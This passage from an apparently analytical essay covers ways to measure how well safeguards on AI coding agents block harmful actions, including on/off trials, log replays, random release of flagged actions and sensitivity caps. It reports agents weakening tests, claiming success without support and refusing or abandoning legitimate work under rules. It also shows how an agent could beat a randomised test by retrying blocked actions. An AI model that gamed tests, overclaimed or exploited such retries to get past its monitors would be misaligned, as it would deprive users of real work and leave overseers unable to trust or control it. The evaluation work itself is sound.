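They also found a fault in the version of AttriGuard they tested. After some blocks, it skipped its ordinary check on the next batch of actions. Of 168 sensitive actions in the guarded runs, 18 ran unchecked, and two of those produced the unauthorised effect. An analyst who graded only the blocks would miss these 18 actions, but a comparison of harm rates includes them.

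*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested a safeguard that gives a coding agent rules learned from past failures, such as not weakening a test to make it pass, and loads those relevant to the current instruction. The safeguard blocks no actions, so block precision doesn't apply, but its effect on harm can still be measured. The researchers gave Claude Code 100 tasks, each with one step planted to provoke bad behaviour, and ran every task three times with the rules and three times without. Reviewers found abnormal behaviour, such as unsafe commands or unsupported claims of success, in 207 of 300 runs without the rules (69.0%) and 80 of 300 with them (26.7%). The rules therefore prevented abnormal behaviour in between 42% and 69% of runs (author's arithmetic).

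The results by task narrow this range. Forty-one tasks showed abnormal behaviour only without the rules, three only with them, 33 in both conditions and 23 in neither. If a task counts as abnormal when any of its three runs was, then no guarded run in the 41 tasks was abnormal, and every abnormal unguarded run there counts as saved. The 33 tasks abnormal in both conditions had 99 guarded runs, of which at least 71 were abnormal, so at most 28 more runs could have been saved. The share saved is between about 43% and 50% (author's arithmetic). The upper end is probably a little low, because three runs are too few to show precisely how often a task goes wrong.

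Three reviewers also judged each guarded run, and credited the rules with preventing abnormal behaviour in 129 of the 300 runs (43%) and causing it in seven. Those figures fit the range, but the reviewers had to compare each run with other runs of the same task, and the agent might have behaved differently on another try. They could also tell which runs had the rules. In 58 guarded runs the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work, which it never did without the rules. Even so, the share of runs that succeeded on every criterion rose from 21.7% to 35.0% with the rules.

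Anthropic commissioned a similar comparison from Trajectory Labs, using 72 scenarios in which hidden instructions try to hijack an agent, each run ten times. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The table lists the trials together, and its last two columns are the author's arithmetic.

| Test | Harm rate, safeguard off | Harm rate, safeguard on | Share of runs saved | Share of runs made worse |
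|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented log | 12.5% | 9.0% | 3.5% to 12.5% | 0 to 9.0% |
| AttriGuard under conflicting text | 24.3% | 2.9% | 21.4% to 24.3% | 0 to 2.9% |
| AgentGuard | 69.0% | 26.7% | 42.3% to 69.0% | 0 to 26.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | 19.0% | 5.8% | 13.2% to 19.0% | 0 to 5.8% |

In the same evaluation, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average 0.09% of the time without auto mode and never with it. Even a perfect classifier could have prevented a successful attack in at most 0.09% of those runs. The harm a safeguard prevents depends on how often the agent would have done damage without it, so the figure for one agent is weak evidence about another.

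In the other published tests, the rates with the safeguard off are high because the researchers designed the tasks to go wrong. Trials on ordinary work would need to be far larger. If 1 task in 1,000 ended in harm without a safeguard and the safeguard halved that rate, an operator would need about 47,000 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (author's arithmetic). About 47 tasks in the unguarded group would end in harm, and the estimate of the safeguard's effect would still be rough.

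### Replaying runs made without the safeguard

If unguarded runs already exist, an operator can apply the safeguard to each logged action. Every action in those runs has an outcome, so the operator can look up whether the ones the safeguard would have blocked did harm.

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tests a safeguard that checks each action against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Five small Qwen models each did 278 simulated customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark three times: once without the safeguard, once with a version that only refused forbidden actions, and once with a version that also explained which rule the action broke. The safeguard blocked 1,702 actions in the guarded runs. Replaying the 1,390 unguarded runs through the rules revealed at least 33 forbidden actions, in 28 runs, that had executed and changed something.

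The two guarded versions together had twice as many runs as the unguarded version, so the fair comparison is about 851 stopped actions to 33, or 26 to one (author's arithmetic). Reporting each block as a prevented violation would therefore probably be a large exaggeration. Of the 1,702 stops, 72 were technical faults and 164 came only from rules stricter than the benchmark's own policy. Agents also repeated actions. After bare refusals, the safeguard stopped 983 actions, of which 620 were distinct. Explanations reduced this to 719 actions, of which 526 were distinct. Many stopped actions could never have worked, because the agents were calling tools that exist only on the customer's device. The replay found 312 invalid actions in the unguarded runs, and none of them changed anything.

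The 33 is also not the number of violations prevented, because a replay can't check whether the customer had consented. Of the stopped actions, 338 were changes that the customer hadn't confirmed. If all of these would otherwise have gone through, they would add about 169 violations per 1,390 runs, five times as many as the replay found (author's arithmetic). Breaking a rule may also do no harm, so neither count gives precision in the sense used here.

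The same experiment also compared runs with and without the safeguard. A language model judged that the agent had broken the benchmark's policy in 9.7% of runs without the safeguard, 5.6% of runs with unexplained refusals and 6.5% of runs with explained refusals. That is three or four fewer flagged runs per hundred with the safeguard, which stopped about 61 actions per hundred runs (author's arithmetic). This difference is also approximate, because the judge was one of the models under test and an audit found that some of its verdicts ignored evidence the safeguard had seen.

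A replay is reliable only up to the first action the safeguard would have stopped. A guarded agent would then have received a refusal and done something else, so the rest of the log doesn't show what it would have done. On a second benchmark, DTap, which contains attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues set the models to always choose their most likely output, so that guarded and unguarded runs should match exactly until the first stop. They did so in 82.8% of pairs, and the researchers counted only those pairs.

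In those pairs, excluding medical tasks, the safeguard would have stopped something in 72.6% of attack runs and 76.2% of harmless ones. Attacks therefore made up 65% of the runs with a stop and 66% of all runs (author's arithmetic), so a stop was no evidence of an attack. A safeguard can still prevent a lot of harm when its blocks hardly distinguish attacks from harmless runs. Across all the DTap tasks, this one reduced the success of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% by refusing nearly all changes, since the test had given the agents permission only to read. Success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

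### Letting a random share of flagged actions run

The operator can measure block precision by releasing some flagged actions at random and observing what they do. If the operator had released 50 of the 500 blocked actions in the invented log and ten had done harm, precision would be about 20%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 33%. Recall would be between about 22% and 45%, compared with a range of 0 to 71.5% from the log alone. These figures are the author's own calculations. The test would have allowed ten harms that the safeguard would have prevented.

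Random release provides *overlap*, meaning that actions with the same recorded features are sometimes blocked and sometimes allowed. It also removes unmeasured confounding, because the classifier's information about the 500 actions had no influence on which 50 ran.

A more accurate estimate of precision requires allowing more harm. Estimating a precision of 20% to within 5 percentage points either way takes about 250 releases, which result in about 50 harms (author's arithmetic). That is still far fewer actions than the roughly 245,000 needed for the same accuracy in the logging-only period discussed earlier, because every released action bears directly on precision.

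An agent can defeat a randomised test by retrying blocked actions. If each flagged attempt has an independent 10% chance of release, an agent gets through 27% of the time with three attempts at the same action and 88% of the time with twenty (author's arithmetic). The operator should therefore randomise once for each underlying action and apply the result to every retry.

A randomised test is less risky if the released actions can't do lasting damage. Dai and Wang started every run in a fresh container, so the abnormal behaviour in 207 runs didn't carry over into later runs. A container works well for file changes but is less useful for a message to a customer or a deletion on a shared server, because the harm occurs outside the container. An operator could therefore release only actions whose worst plausible result would score 0 on Anthropic's severity scale, though the estimate would then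 apply only to those actions.

Suppose 400 of the 500 blocked actions are reversible and the other 100 are not. The operator releases 50 of the 400, and ten do harm, for instance by making somebody spend an hour restoring a folder. Precision is about 20% among the 400 but could be anything from 0 to 100% among the other 100. Overall precision is therefore between 16% and 36%, or between 9% and 46% after allowing for sampling error in the 50 releases (author's arithmetic). Some actions may have to stay in the second group permanently. Auto mode has a category of "hard denies", which the classifier is designed never to approve. These include sending code or secrets outside the organisation.

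### Planted commands and paid testers

Researchers can test a safeguard without causing harm if they already know which actions are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

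Every planted command was dangerous, so the study measures only recall, and a safeguard that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The study doesn't measure how often testers or auto mode would have refused a harmless command, so it can't be used to calculate the precision of either. Testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would have had less serious consequences for them than on their own projects.

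Recall matters for the choice Anthropic was making. The researchers had both verdicts on every command, so they could count the overlap, which on/off trials can't measure. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. If the two reviewers had seen different commands, their miss rates (86.4% for testers, 11.0% for auto mode) would only have put the share of commands that auto mode would catch and testers would miss between 75% and 86%. The actual share in this sample was 76%. Together, auto mode and the testers would have caught 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone (author's arithmetic).

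### Randomising the advice in a bail court

Switching a safeguard off, even for a few randomly chosen cases, may be unacceptable or illegal. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, instead randomised whether a judge received an algorithm's advice. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. The algorithm scores the person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime, and recommends one of the two options. The judge made every decision, with or without the advice.

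Bail decisions leave selective labels, so the judge's error rates with and without the advice can't be calculated, but the difference between them can. Random assignment gives the cases with advice and the cases without it the same expected share of people who would behave well if released. If the advice leads the judge to release fewer of these people, it must lead the judge to require bail from correspondingly more. The argument also requires that the advice affect people only through the judge's decision, which is why arrested people didn't know whether the judge had seen it.

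An operator could use the same reasoning to compare two versions of a safeguard without ever turning it off. Suppose that in 100,000 actions a stricter version blocks 800 instead of 500 and lets 150 harmful actions through instead of 199. Of its 300 extra blocks, 49 stopped harmful actions and 251 stopped harmless ones. The precision of the extra blocks is therefore about 16%, or between 4% and 29% with sampling error in the harm counts (author's arithmetic), but the precision of each version on its own remains unknown. D'Amour points out that this comparison requires only the rate at which each system lets cases through and the rate at which those cases go wrong, both of which practitioners already track. For agents, it also requires that the stricter version doesn't change which actions they propose later.

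In Dane County, the advice made little difference. The judge disagreed with the algorithm in 30.1% of 943 cases decided without the advice and 24.5% of 948 decided with it, and the judge's error rate was unchanged. The algorithm did not decide any cases alone, so the researchers could only bound how well it would have done. In 89 of the 943 cases without advice, the judge required cash bail and the algorithm would not have, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved without it. If both kinds of mistake count equally, those 89 cases leave a range 19 percentage points wide for the difference in error rates between judge and algorithm (author's arithmetic, ignoring recorded characteristics). Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining the two groups, since some outcomes missing from one group can be observed in the other.

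The bounds were still tight enough to show that the algorithm alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. The algorithm was harsher: it recommended cash bail in 36.5% of the 943 cases, while the judge required it in 25.2% (author's arithmetic). When the judge released someone the algorithm would have held, the outcome was on record. Other bail studies rely on differences in strictness between judges, so they have to assume conditions that random assignment guarantees.

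## When allowed actions say something about blocked ones

Capping hidden influence and releasing actions at random both use actions that ran to learn about blocked ones, which worst-case bounds don't do. This inference is only as good as the resemblance between the two groups. How the safeguard decides what to block determines whether a log contains allowed actions that resemble the blocked ones.

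### A human approver and a fixed rule

Suppose a person approves an agent's commands. On Monday she lets it delete a folder of old results. On Thursday she refuses a similar deletion because a colleague has just told her that he still needs the files. The log shows the same type of command in the same directory both times. The log therefore has overlap but also unmeasured confounding, because the colleague's remark affected her verdict and is relevant to the harm. Caps like Tan's and Rosenbaum's were designed for this situation.

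Now suppose a classifier applies a fixed rule and the operator logs everything it reads. No hidden information can have influenced the verdict, but the rule always returns the same verdict for the same input, so no allowed action has the same input as a blocked one. The adjustment that Chen and colleagues describe for selectively labelled data therefore fails for both safeguards. It fails for the human approver because the log omits something that influenced both verdict and harm, and for the classifier because some actions have no chance of being allowed.

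Without overlap, a cap cannot narrow the range for precision. Tan's formula calculates that range from m, the harm rate of allowed actions with the same recorded features as the blocked ones, and here there are no such actions. The odds of a block are infinite, and multiplying or dividing them by L leaves them infinite. Any harm rate among the blocked actions therefore satisfies the cap, even at L = 1, where the model assumes no hidden influence. Precision could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, for each group of identical inputs and for all blocks together. An operator who logs more of what the classifier reads can justify a smaller L, but will find fewer allowed actions that match the blocked ones.

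Claude Code's blocks include extreme cases of both kinds. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user's deny rules apply in every mode, so while a rule is in place, that user's log will contain no allowed examples of what it forbids. By contrast, a denial issued because the server returned no verdict gives little information about the command. If the operator can resubmit the same input later and the classifier clears it, the harm rate of other cleared actions is a reasonable estimate for that one. This estimate assumes that checks fail equally often for dangerous and safe actions, which would be wrong if, for example, long sessions were both riskier and more likely to time out.

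### What coarse grouping hides

An analyst can always create overlap by ignoring detail. Of the 500 deletions used earlier, the safeguard blocked 100 and allowed 400, and 40 of the allowed ones did harm. Suppose its rule was to block every deletion on a shared server and allow every deletion on the user's own machine. If the analysis accounts for location, the precision of the 100 blocks could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If the analyst ignores location and groups all 500 deletions together, the safeguard appears to block one deletion in five, and Tan's model gives a precision of 10% at L = 1 and 5% to 20% at L = 2.

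Dropping the location column gives the analyst no new information and makes location an unmeasured confounder. The cap, L, now limits how much more often shared deletions do harm than local ones. If 60 of the 100 blocked deletions would have done harm, that is six times the rate among the allowed ones, so the true precision lies outside the range for any L below 6 (author's arithmetic). Setting the cap at 2 means assuming that deleting a colleague's files is at most twice as likely to do harm as deleting one's own, though it might seem cautious to someone who doesn't know the rule and thinks of the cap as allowing for unknown influences.

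Dropping detail is much less dangerous in a randomised trial than in an ordinary log. Ji, Lei and Spector (2026) point out in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* that a researcher with randomised data can ignore every recorded characteristic and still get valid, though wider, bounds. Random assignment keeps those characteristics from influencing who receives the treatment, whereas in an ordinary log they may be the reason an action was blocked.

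### Actions that a filter flagged and a second check released

In auto mode, the actions that the fast filter flags but the second pass allows are a more natural comparison group. At Anthropic's published rates, the filter flags about 850 of every 10,000 harmless calls and the second pass blocks about 40 of those, so roughly 810 run anyway (author's arithmetic). An operator who logs the filter's verdicts can look up what happened after those 810. They should resemble the blocked actions more than the rest of the log does, because the filter flagged both groups.

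An operator who treats the released actions as representative of the blocked ones is assuming that the second pass sorted them without regard to harm. But the second pass is meant to pick out the dangerous actions, and it reasons about each one before deciding, though it has no more information than the filter.

The published rates suggest that the sorting matters a lot. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the filter flags 934 of the 1,000 harmful actions in every million. The second pass blocks 830 of these and releases 104, along with about 80,900 harmless actions, so about 0.13% of released actions are harmful. That is between seven and eight times the rate among all allowed actions, so the filter does find a more relevant group. But the precision of the blocks is 17%, about 130 times the harm rate among released actions. An analyst who compared blocked actions with released ones and set L =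 5 would conclude that precision was below 0.7% (author's arithmetic). These figures are rough because the 104 comes from the difference between two miss rates, which amounts to about five of Anthropic's 52 real cases.

The released actions can provide a safe lower limit on precision. If the second pass does no worse than chance, the blocked actions are at least as likely to be harmful as the released ones, so precision is at least 0.13%. This limit is too low to be of much help to an operator who wants to know whether precision is 10% or 60%.

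### Verdicts that change on a rerun

A classifier built on a language model may give different verdicts on the same input. The log then has overlap even at full detail, and only chance separates the blocked actions with that input from the allowed ones. This amounts to a small, unplanned random-release experiment.

To use this method, the operator reruns the classifier on logged inputs to estimate each action's chance of being blocked. This is safe because the commands themselves don't run again. Suppose the classifier blocks an input in 60% of reruns. About 60 such actions were blocked for every 40 that ran, so each allowed one should count as 1.5 blocked ones. The weighted harm rate of the allowed actions then estimates the precision of blocks on inputs that the classifier sometimes allows. The method needs no cap, provided the log holds the classifier's whole input and the classifier hasn't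 changed since.

Published tests of model judges suggest that such blocks are a minority. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge compared pairs of answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, on identical inputs and at the setting meant to minimise randomness. It returned the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the prompts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used a judge for a task closer to a safeguard's, deciding whether agents had admitted leaving work unfinished. The judge gave the same verdict in all eight runs on 705 of 774 cases (91.1%). Verdicts can change more often than this. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of outcomes changed on an identical rerun, but that test also compared pairs of answers, and the paper notes that the rate for a judge that classifies single items would need to be measured separately.

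Suppose that 50 of the 500 blocks in the invented log could have gone either way, and that their estimated precision is 20%, or ten harmful actions. Nothing is known about the other 450, so overall precision lies between 2% and 92%. If the operator assumes that the 450 actions the classifier would always block are at least as likely to be harmful as the 50 it might have allowed, the range narrows to between 20% and 92% (author's arithmetic). Comparing blocked actions with all allowed ones gave a lower bound of only 0.2%. The assumption fails if the classifier always blocks those actions because they match a rule. For example, it might block every forced delete with an unassigned variable, although most of those deletes would have been harmless.

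An action that the classifier blocks in all eight runs could still have up to a 31% chance of getting through, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs that all block it (author's arithmetic). More reruns might therefore reveal more overlap. But an allowed action that had only a 1% chance of getting through has to represent 99 blocked ones, and simulations by Zhao and colleagues showed that estimates that depend on a few such actions are unreliable.

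### Assuming that harm changes gradually with a score

Some classifiers return a score instead of a verdict, and the operator blocks everything above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a blocked action that scores 0.81 is probably not very different from an allowed one that scores 0.79. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) uses that intuition to derive bounds. Its method is for logs collected under a rule that gave some actions zero probability, as sensible rules do when an action could be costly or unethical to try.

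They assume that the average outcome can't change faster than a fixed rate as the features change. Call the limit K, since L already stands for the cap on hidden influence. An allowed action with a known harm rate then limits the harm rate of any blocked action, and the limit loosens with the distance between them:

highest possible harm rate = lowest value, over all allowed actions, of (their harm rate + K × distance).

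The lowest possible harm rate for a blocked action is the highest value of (harm rate − K × distance) across the allowed actions. Khan and colleagues prove that these two calculations give the tightest bounds that the assumption permits. Comparing blocked actions with one another can't tighten the bounds, because the distance from an allowed action through a second blocked action is never shorter than the direct distance.

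Suppose the safeguard blocks every action that scores 0.8 or more, the scores of its 100 blocked actions are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, and allowed actions just below the threshold did harm 10% of the time. The table shows the resulting range for precision (author's arithmetic), with and without the further assumption that harm never becomes less likely as the score rises. Khan and colleagues discuss that kind of assumption for medical risk scores.

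| Most that the harm rate can change per 0.1 of score | Precision | Precision if harm never falls as the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points (K = 1) | 2.5% to 20% | 10% to 20% |
| 50 percentage points (K = 5) | 0.5% to 60% | 10% to 60% |
| No limit | 0 to 100% | 10% to 100% |

With no limit on K, the method gives the worst-case bounds. The limit applies to average harm rates, not single actions, so it still holds in cases like the two identical `make clean && make` commands, one harmless and one disastrous. Both have the same score, and the harm rate at that score is an average over them.

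A log can show that K is too small. If the harm rate of allowed actions rose from 1% at a score of 0.7 to 10% just below 0.8, a limit of 5 points per 0.1 would be wrong. But a short log may not reveal this. In Khan and colleagues' tests on data with eight features, K = 1 conflicted with about a fifth of samples of 1,000 cases and nearly all samples of 2,000. K = 2 never conflicted with samples of up to 4,000 cases, but it conflicted with nine in ten samples of 10,000.

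No sample of allowed actions, however large, can reveal a jump in harm at the threshold, because the actions beyond it never ran. Operators may have reason to expect such a jump. For example, auto mode's hard denies cover sending secrets outside the organisation, and Anthropic presumably drew the line there because it thought harm rises sharply beyond it. A smooth change in harm is more plausible when the score reflects many small signs of danger than when a single rule dominates it. The choice of score also matters, because a score that measures how clearly the user authorised an action may be only weakly related to harm.

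### Approvers of different strictness

Overlap can also come from using more than one approver. Suppose an operator randomly assigns each proposed action to one of two approvers. The strict one blocks 10% of the actions it receives and the lenient one blocks 1%. Harmful actions that get through make up 0.5% of all the actions the strict approver receives and 1.2% of all those the lenient one receives. Every percentage in the table except precision is a share of all the actions received by the approver in question (author's arithmetic).

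| | Strict approver | Lenient approver |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 10% | 1% |
| Allowed and harmful | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Base rate of harm, from this approver's record alone | 0.5% to 10.5% | 1.2% to 2.2% |
| Base rate of harm, from both records | 1.2% to 2.2% | 1.2% to 2.2% |
| Blocked and harmful | 0.7% to 1.7% | 0 to 1.0% |
| Block precision | 7% to 17% | 0 to 100% |

Each approver's record alone gives a worst-case range for the base rate. The low end assumes that none of the actions it blocked were harmful, and the high end assumes that all of them were. Random assignment means that both approvers face the same base rate, so it must lie in both ranges, which overlap from 1.2% to 2.2%. Subtracting the harmful actions that the strict approver let through, 0.5% of all actions, leaves 0.7% to 1.7%. Dividing by its 10% block rate gives a precision of 7% to 17%.

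The lenient approver's precision remains completely unknown because its record sets both ends of the shared range. The strict approver's record would help only if it ruled out part of that range, and here it doesn't. In general, an approver can be judged by comparison with a more lenient one, but the most lenient approver has no such comparison. The width of the strict approver's range is the lenient approver's block rate divided by the strict approver's, which here is 1 in 10. If the lenient approver had blocked only 0.1% of actions, and the harmful actions it let through had made up 1.9% of all actions, the strict approver's precision would have been between 14% and 15%. Getting this information means letting more harmful actions through. In the table's example, the lenient approver lets through 700 more of them per 100,000 actions than the strict one does (author's arithmetic).

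Economists call a variable like the approver's identity an *instrument* because it changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Chen and colleagues extend bounds that Manski introduced in 1990, and later developed with Pepper, to any number of decision-makers. For each approver, the base rate must be at least the share of actions that were both allowed and harmful, and at most that share plus the share blocked. The overall range runs from the largest of these lower limits to the smallest of the upper limits. Chen and colleagues prove that every value in this range fits the data. As in on/off trials, grouping similar actions may narrow the range.

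### Random assignment and its substitutes

The argument depends on both approvers receiving the same mix of actions. If the operator assigns whole sessions, an agent assigned to the strict approver will be refused more often and propose different actions afterwards, so the base rates will diverge. Assigning each action separately avoids this, because session history then can't differ systematically between the approvers. As with random release, one assignment should cover every retry of the same action.

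Strictness also varies without anyone planning it. The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. But agents do different things at the start and end of real sessions, so treating a fresh approver as the strict one and a tired approver as the lenient one would break the assumption of a common base rate. A change of classifier raises the same problem. In March 2026, Anthropic ran auto mode's classifier on Sonnet 4.6, and by autumn the default was Sonnet 5. Comparing the logs from before and after would mix the effect of the new classifier with changes in the agent, its users and their work.

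Recent versions of Claude Code let users choose the classifier model, so an operator could randomise between models instead. Rewording the classifier's policy may be an easier way to create a second version. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models that judge whether an agent behaved safely. Rewording the policy changed some verdicts even on unambiguous cases, by an estimated 2.7 to 6.5 percentage points, counting only answers that the researchers could parse. In one case, a judge rated an agent's correct refusal of a plainly illegal request as unsafe in every rerun, but rated it as safe after the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy.

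Such arbitrary disagreements are useful because they have little to do with harm. An operator could run two wordings on every action, log both verdicts and choose at random which one to enforce. When the wordings disagreed, the action would run about half the time, and the operator would see whether it did harm. If each wording blocked 500 actions and they agreed on 470, the operator would have a comparison group for the other 30 that each one blocked, but not for the 470.

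### When different approvers give a single figure

Some studies also calculate a single number from differences in strictness. In the example, the lenient approver lets through an extra 9% of actions and an extra 0.7% that are harmful, and dividing 0.7 by 9 gives 7.8%. If the strict approver blocks everything that the lenient one would, 7.8% is the harm rate among the actions on which they differ. The 7.8% is also the base rate for all actions under a condition that Chen and colleagues call *no unmeasured common effect modifiers*. Among actions with the same recorded features, the gap between the approvers' chances of allowing an action must be unrelated to how likely that action is to do harm.

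The condition is false in this example. The bounds put the base rate at no more than 2.2%, and 7.8% is well above that (author's arithmetic). This is unsurprising, since a strict approver presumably refuses more of the suspicious actions than a more lenient one does, but about as few of the ordinary ones. The actions on which the two differ would then be worse than average.

Chen and colleagues describe three situations in which the condition holds. First, the log may contain everything needed to predict harm. Second, hidden influences on the verdict may be independent of hidden influences on harm, as when approvers refuse more when they are tired and the harm depends on what a branch contains. Third, hidden information may affect every approver's chance of allowing an action by the same amount, so that the gap between approvers is the same for safe and dangerous actions. This would be true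 of a strict approver whose extra refusals came from a faulty connection that blocked 9% of all actions at random. Chen and colleagues think these restrictions may be too strong in practice. When the calculation gives a figure inside the bounds, the log isn't enough to tell whether the condition holds.

The single figure may not be the better choice even when its condition holds. Chen and colleagues took 10,459 home loan applications with known repayment records, hid some of the outcomes by simulating ten loan officers of varying strictness, and trained programs to predict repayment. Programs trained using the bounds predicted better than those trained using the single figure, even when the researchers had built the simulation to satisfy the condition. They suggest that the ratio is hard to estimate. Its denominator is the difference in strictness between approvers, so when approvers are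 nearly alike, a small error in either one's record can change the result a lot.

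## How large the sensitivity parameter should be

An operator that has only one approver and won't release flagged actions at random has to rely on a cap on hidden influence, and the result depends heavily on that cap. For the 500 deletions used earlier, the same log gave a precision of 5% to 20% at L = 2 and 0.5% to 95.5% at L = 20. Nothing in the log favours either cap. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, VanderWeele and Ding (2017) report the complaint that investigators choose whatever parameters make their results look robust, and concede that this complaint is not unreasonable.

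### A small factor assumes a weak safeguard

Most of the caps in the medical and economic studies described so far were small. The sepsis study used 1.5, and the older method's interval for union wages already included zero at 2. VanderWeele and Ding say that effects of twofold or threefold occur in biomedical and social research but are not particularly common. Small factors suit decisions that are only loosely related to the outcome, such as a doctor's choice between similar patients.

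A safeguard is meant to separate harmful actions from harmless ones, so if it works, the actions it blocks should be many times as likely to be harmful as the ones it allows. The *risk ratio* is the harm rate of blocked actions divided by the harm rate of allowed actions. In the invented log, a risk ratio of 1 means that one of the 500 blocked actions is harmful, and each increase of 1 in the ratio adds one more harmful action (author's arithmetic).

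| Risk ratio | Harmful actions among the 500 blocks | Block precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 50 | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 100 | 20% | 33% |
| 300 | 300 | 60% | 60% |
| 500 | 500 | 100% | 71.5% |

An analyst who caps the ratio at 3 therefore assumes that the safeguard stops at most 1.5% of harmful actions, whereas blocking at random would stop 0.5%. The finding that nearly all the blocks were mistakes would then come from the cap, not the log. Even a precision of 10%, which would irritate many users, requires a ratio of 50. Tan's L has the same problem because it also limits this ratio.

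Published error rates imply far larger numbers. Rosenbaum's G caps the odds ratio, which follows from a safeguard's recall and false positive rate. Anthropic's March 2026 figures for auto mode (83% and 0.4%) give about 1,200, and OpenAI's for Auto-review (90.3% and 0.9%) give about 1,000. On the deliberately ambiguous prompts of AmPermBench, where the labels record authorisation, auto mode's odds ratio was 0.95 (author's arithmetic). The ratio is huge when the good and bad actions in a test differ obviously, and near 1 when they are built to look alike. The ratio for an operator's own traffic could fall anywhere between. It should also be smaller within a group of actions that share recorded features, since those features already account for part of the safeguard's ability to tell good actions from bad.

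Bail researchers have an easier choice because the outcome they study is common. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. To deal with selective labels, it varied how much riskier detained defendants were assumed to be than released ones with similar records. It concluded that the potential gains from using the algorithm were large even after allowing for the missing outcomes. A bail analyst can try every possible multiplier. If 15% of released defendants with a given record missed court, detained defendants could be at most 6.7 times as risky, because all of them would then miss it. In the invented log, the multiplier can go up to 500 (author's arithmetic), so testing values up to 3 covers very little of the range.

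### Benchmarking against recorded features

The most common way to choose a cap is to compare hidden information with something the log records. The analyst leaves out one recorded feature, measures how much the results change, and asks whether anything still hidden could matter as much. Byun and colleagues checked their Paxlovid results this way, and they trace the informal version of the idea to Frank (2000) and Hsu and Small (2013).

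Suppose the log of 500 deletions also recorded whether a backup of the target existed.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed and harmful | Harm rate of allowed deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup exists | 20 | 280 | 7 | 2.5% |
| No backup | 80 | 120 | 33 | 27.5% |
| All | 100 | 400 | 40 | 10% |

If no hidden information influenced the blocks, each blocked deletion was as likely to do harm as the allowed deletions with the same backup status. That gives an estimated precision of 22.5%. Without the backup column the estimate is 10%, a difference of a factor of 2.25. If a hidden feature could change the 22.5% estimate by the same factor in either direction, precision would lie between 10% and 51% (author's arithmetic).

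The benchmark depends on which odds the analyst compares. For Tan's cap, the analyst compares the odds of a block for all deletions, 1 to 4, with the odds for deletions that have a backup, 1 to 14, which differ by a factor of 3.5. For Rosenbaum's, the analyst compares deletions without a backup to those with one, and the odds are 9.3 times as high without. Using each benchmark as the cap in its own model gives similar ranges, 6% to 65% for Tan's and 3% to 66% for Rosenbaum's (author's arithmetic). Problems arise when an analyst computes a benchmark on one scale and uses it as a cap on another.

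McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, define the sensitivity parameter as a multiple of the confounding measured from recorded features. A value of two, for example, means hidden confounding may be at most twice as strong as measured confounding. They illustrate this with 5,000 births in Pennsylvania between 1989 and 1991. After adjusting for recorded characteristics, they estimated that a mother's smoking lowered birth weight by 272 grams. Leaving out the parents' education, the most influential characteristic, changed the estimate by 47 grams. By the point estimates, hidden confounding would have to be more than five times as strong as measured confounding to reduce the effect to zero. The 95% confidence interval reached zero when hidden confounding was about three times as strong.

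The benchmark has its own sampling error, which analysts rarely include. The 47-gram estimate had a confidence interval from 0 to 118 grams. When McClean and colleagues accounted for this error, the result looked less robust for multiples above 2 than the usual method suggested, and part of the interval was tighter for smaller multiples. In the deletion example, the harm rate for deletions with a backup depends on only seven cases, so the factor of 2.25 is also rough.

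The benchmark also depends on the choice of features. If several recorded features carry nearly the same information, leaving out any one of them changes little, and the benchmark makes hidden influence look weak. An operator who logs both a directory and the repository that contains it should therefore leave out the two together. Leaving out an irrelevant feature gives a benchmark that allows no hidden influence. The benchmark becomes infinite if the omitted feature decides the verdict, as it would under the earlier rule that blocked every deletion on a shared server. McClean and colleagues warn that researchers could pick features that make their findings appear hard to overturn, and they offer no general rule against it because the right choice depends on the subject.

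### Confounders unlike anything in the log

The most serious objection to benchmarking is that a hidden factor need not resemble any recorded one. If a user remarked that some results existed in only one copy, experiments with the backup column or the command type can't show how much that remark affected the classifier's decision. The features missing from a log are also not a random selection, because operators record what is easy to record. A short free-text message that changes the meaning of a command is harder to turn into a column than a directory name is.

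A benchmark helps readers debate the choice of L, because it is easier to discuss whether the user's messages could matter three times as much as backup status than whether L should be 3 or 10. But it doesn't show that the answer is correct.

Operators of automated safeguards have better evidence for choosing the parameter, because they can run the safeguard again. They can hide the user's messages from the classifier, rerun it on logged actions and count how many verdicts change. A doctor can't remake a ten-year-old decision as if they had never seen the patient. Reruns measure how strongly the hidden information affected the verdict, but not how strongly it affected harm. Operators need the first measurement to set the cap on the odds of a block, because that cap concerns only the verdict.

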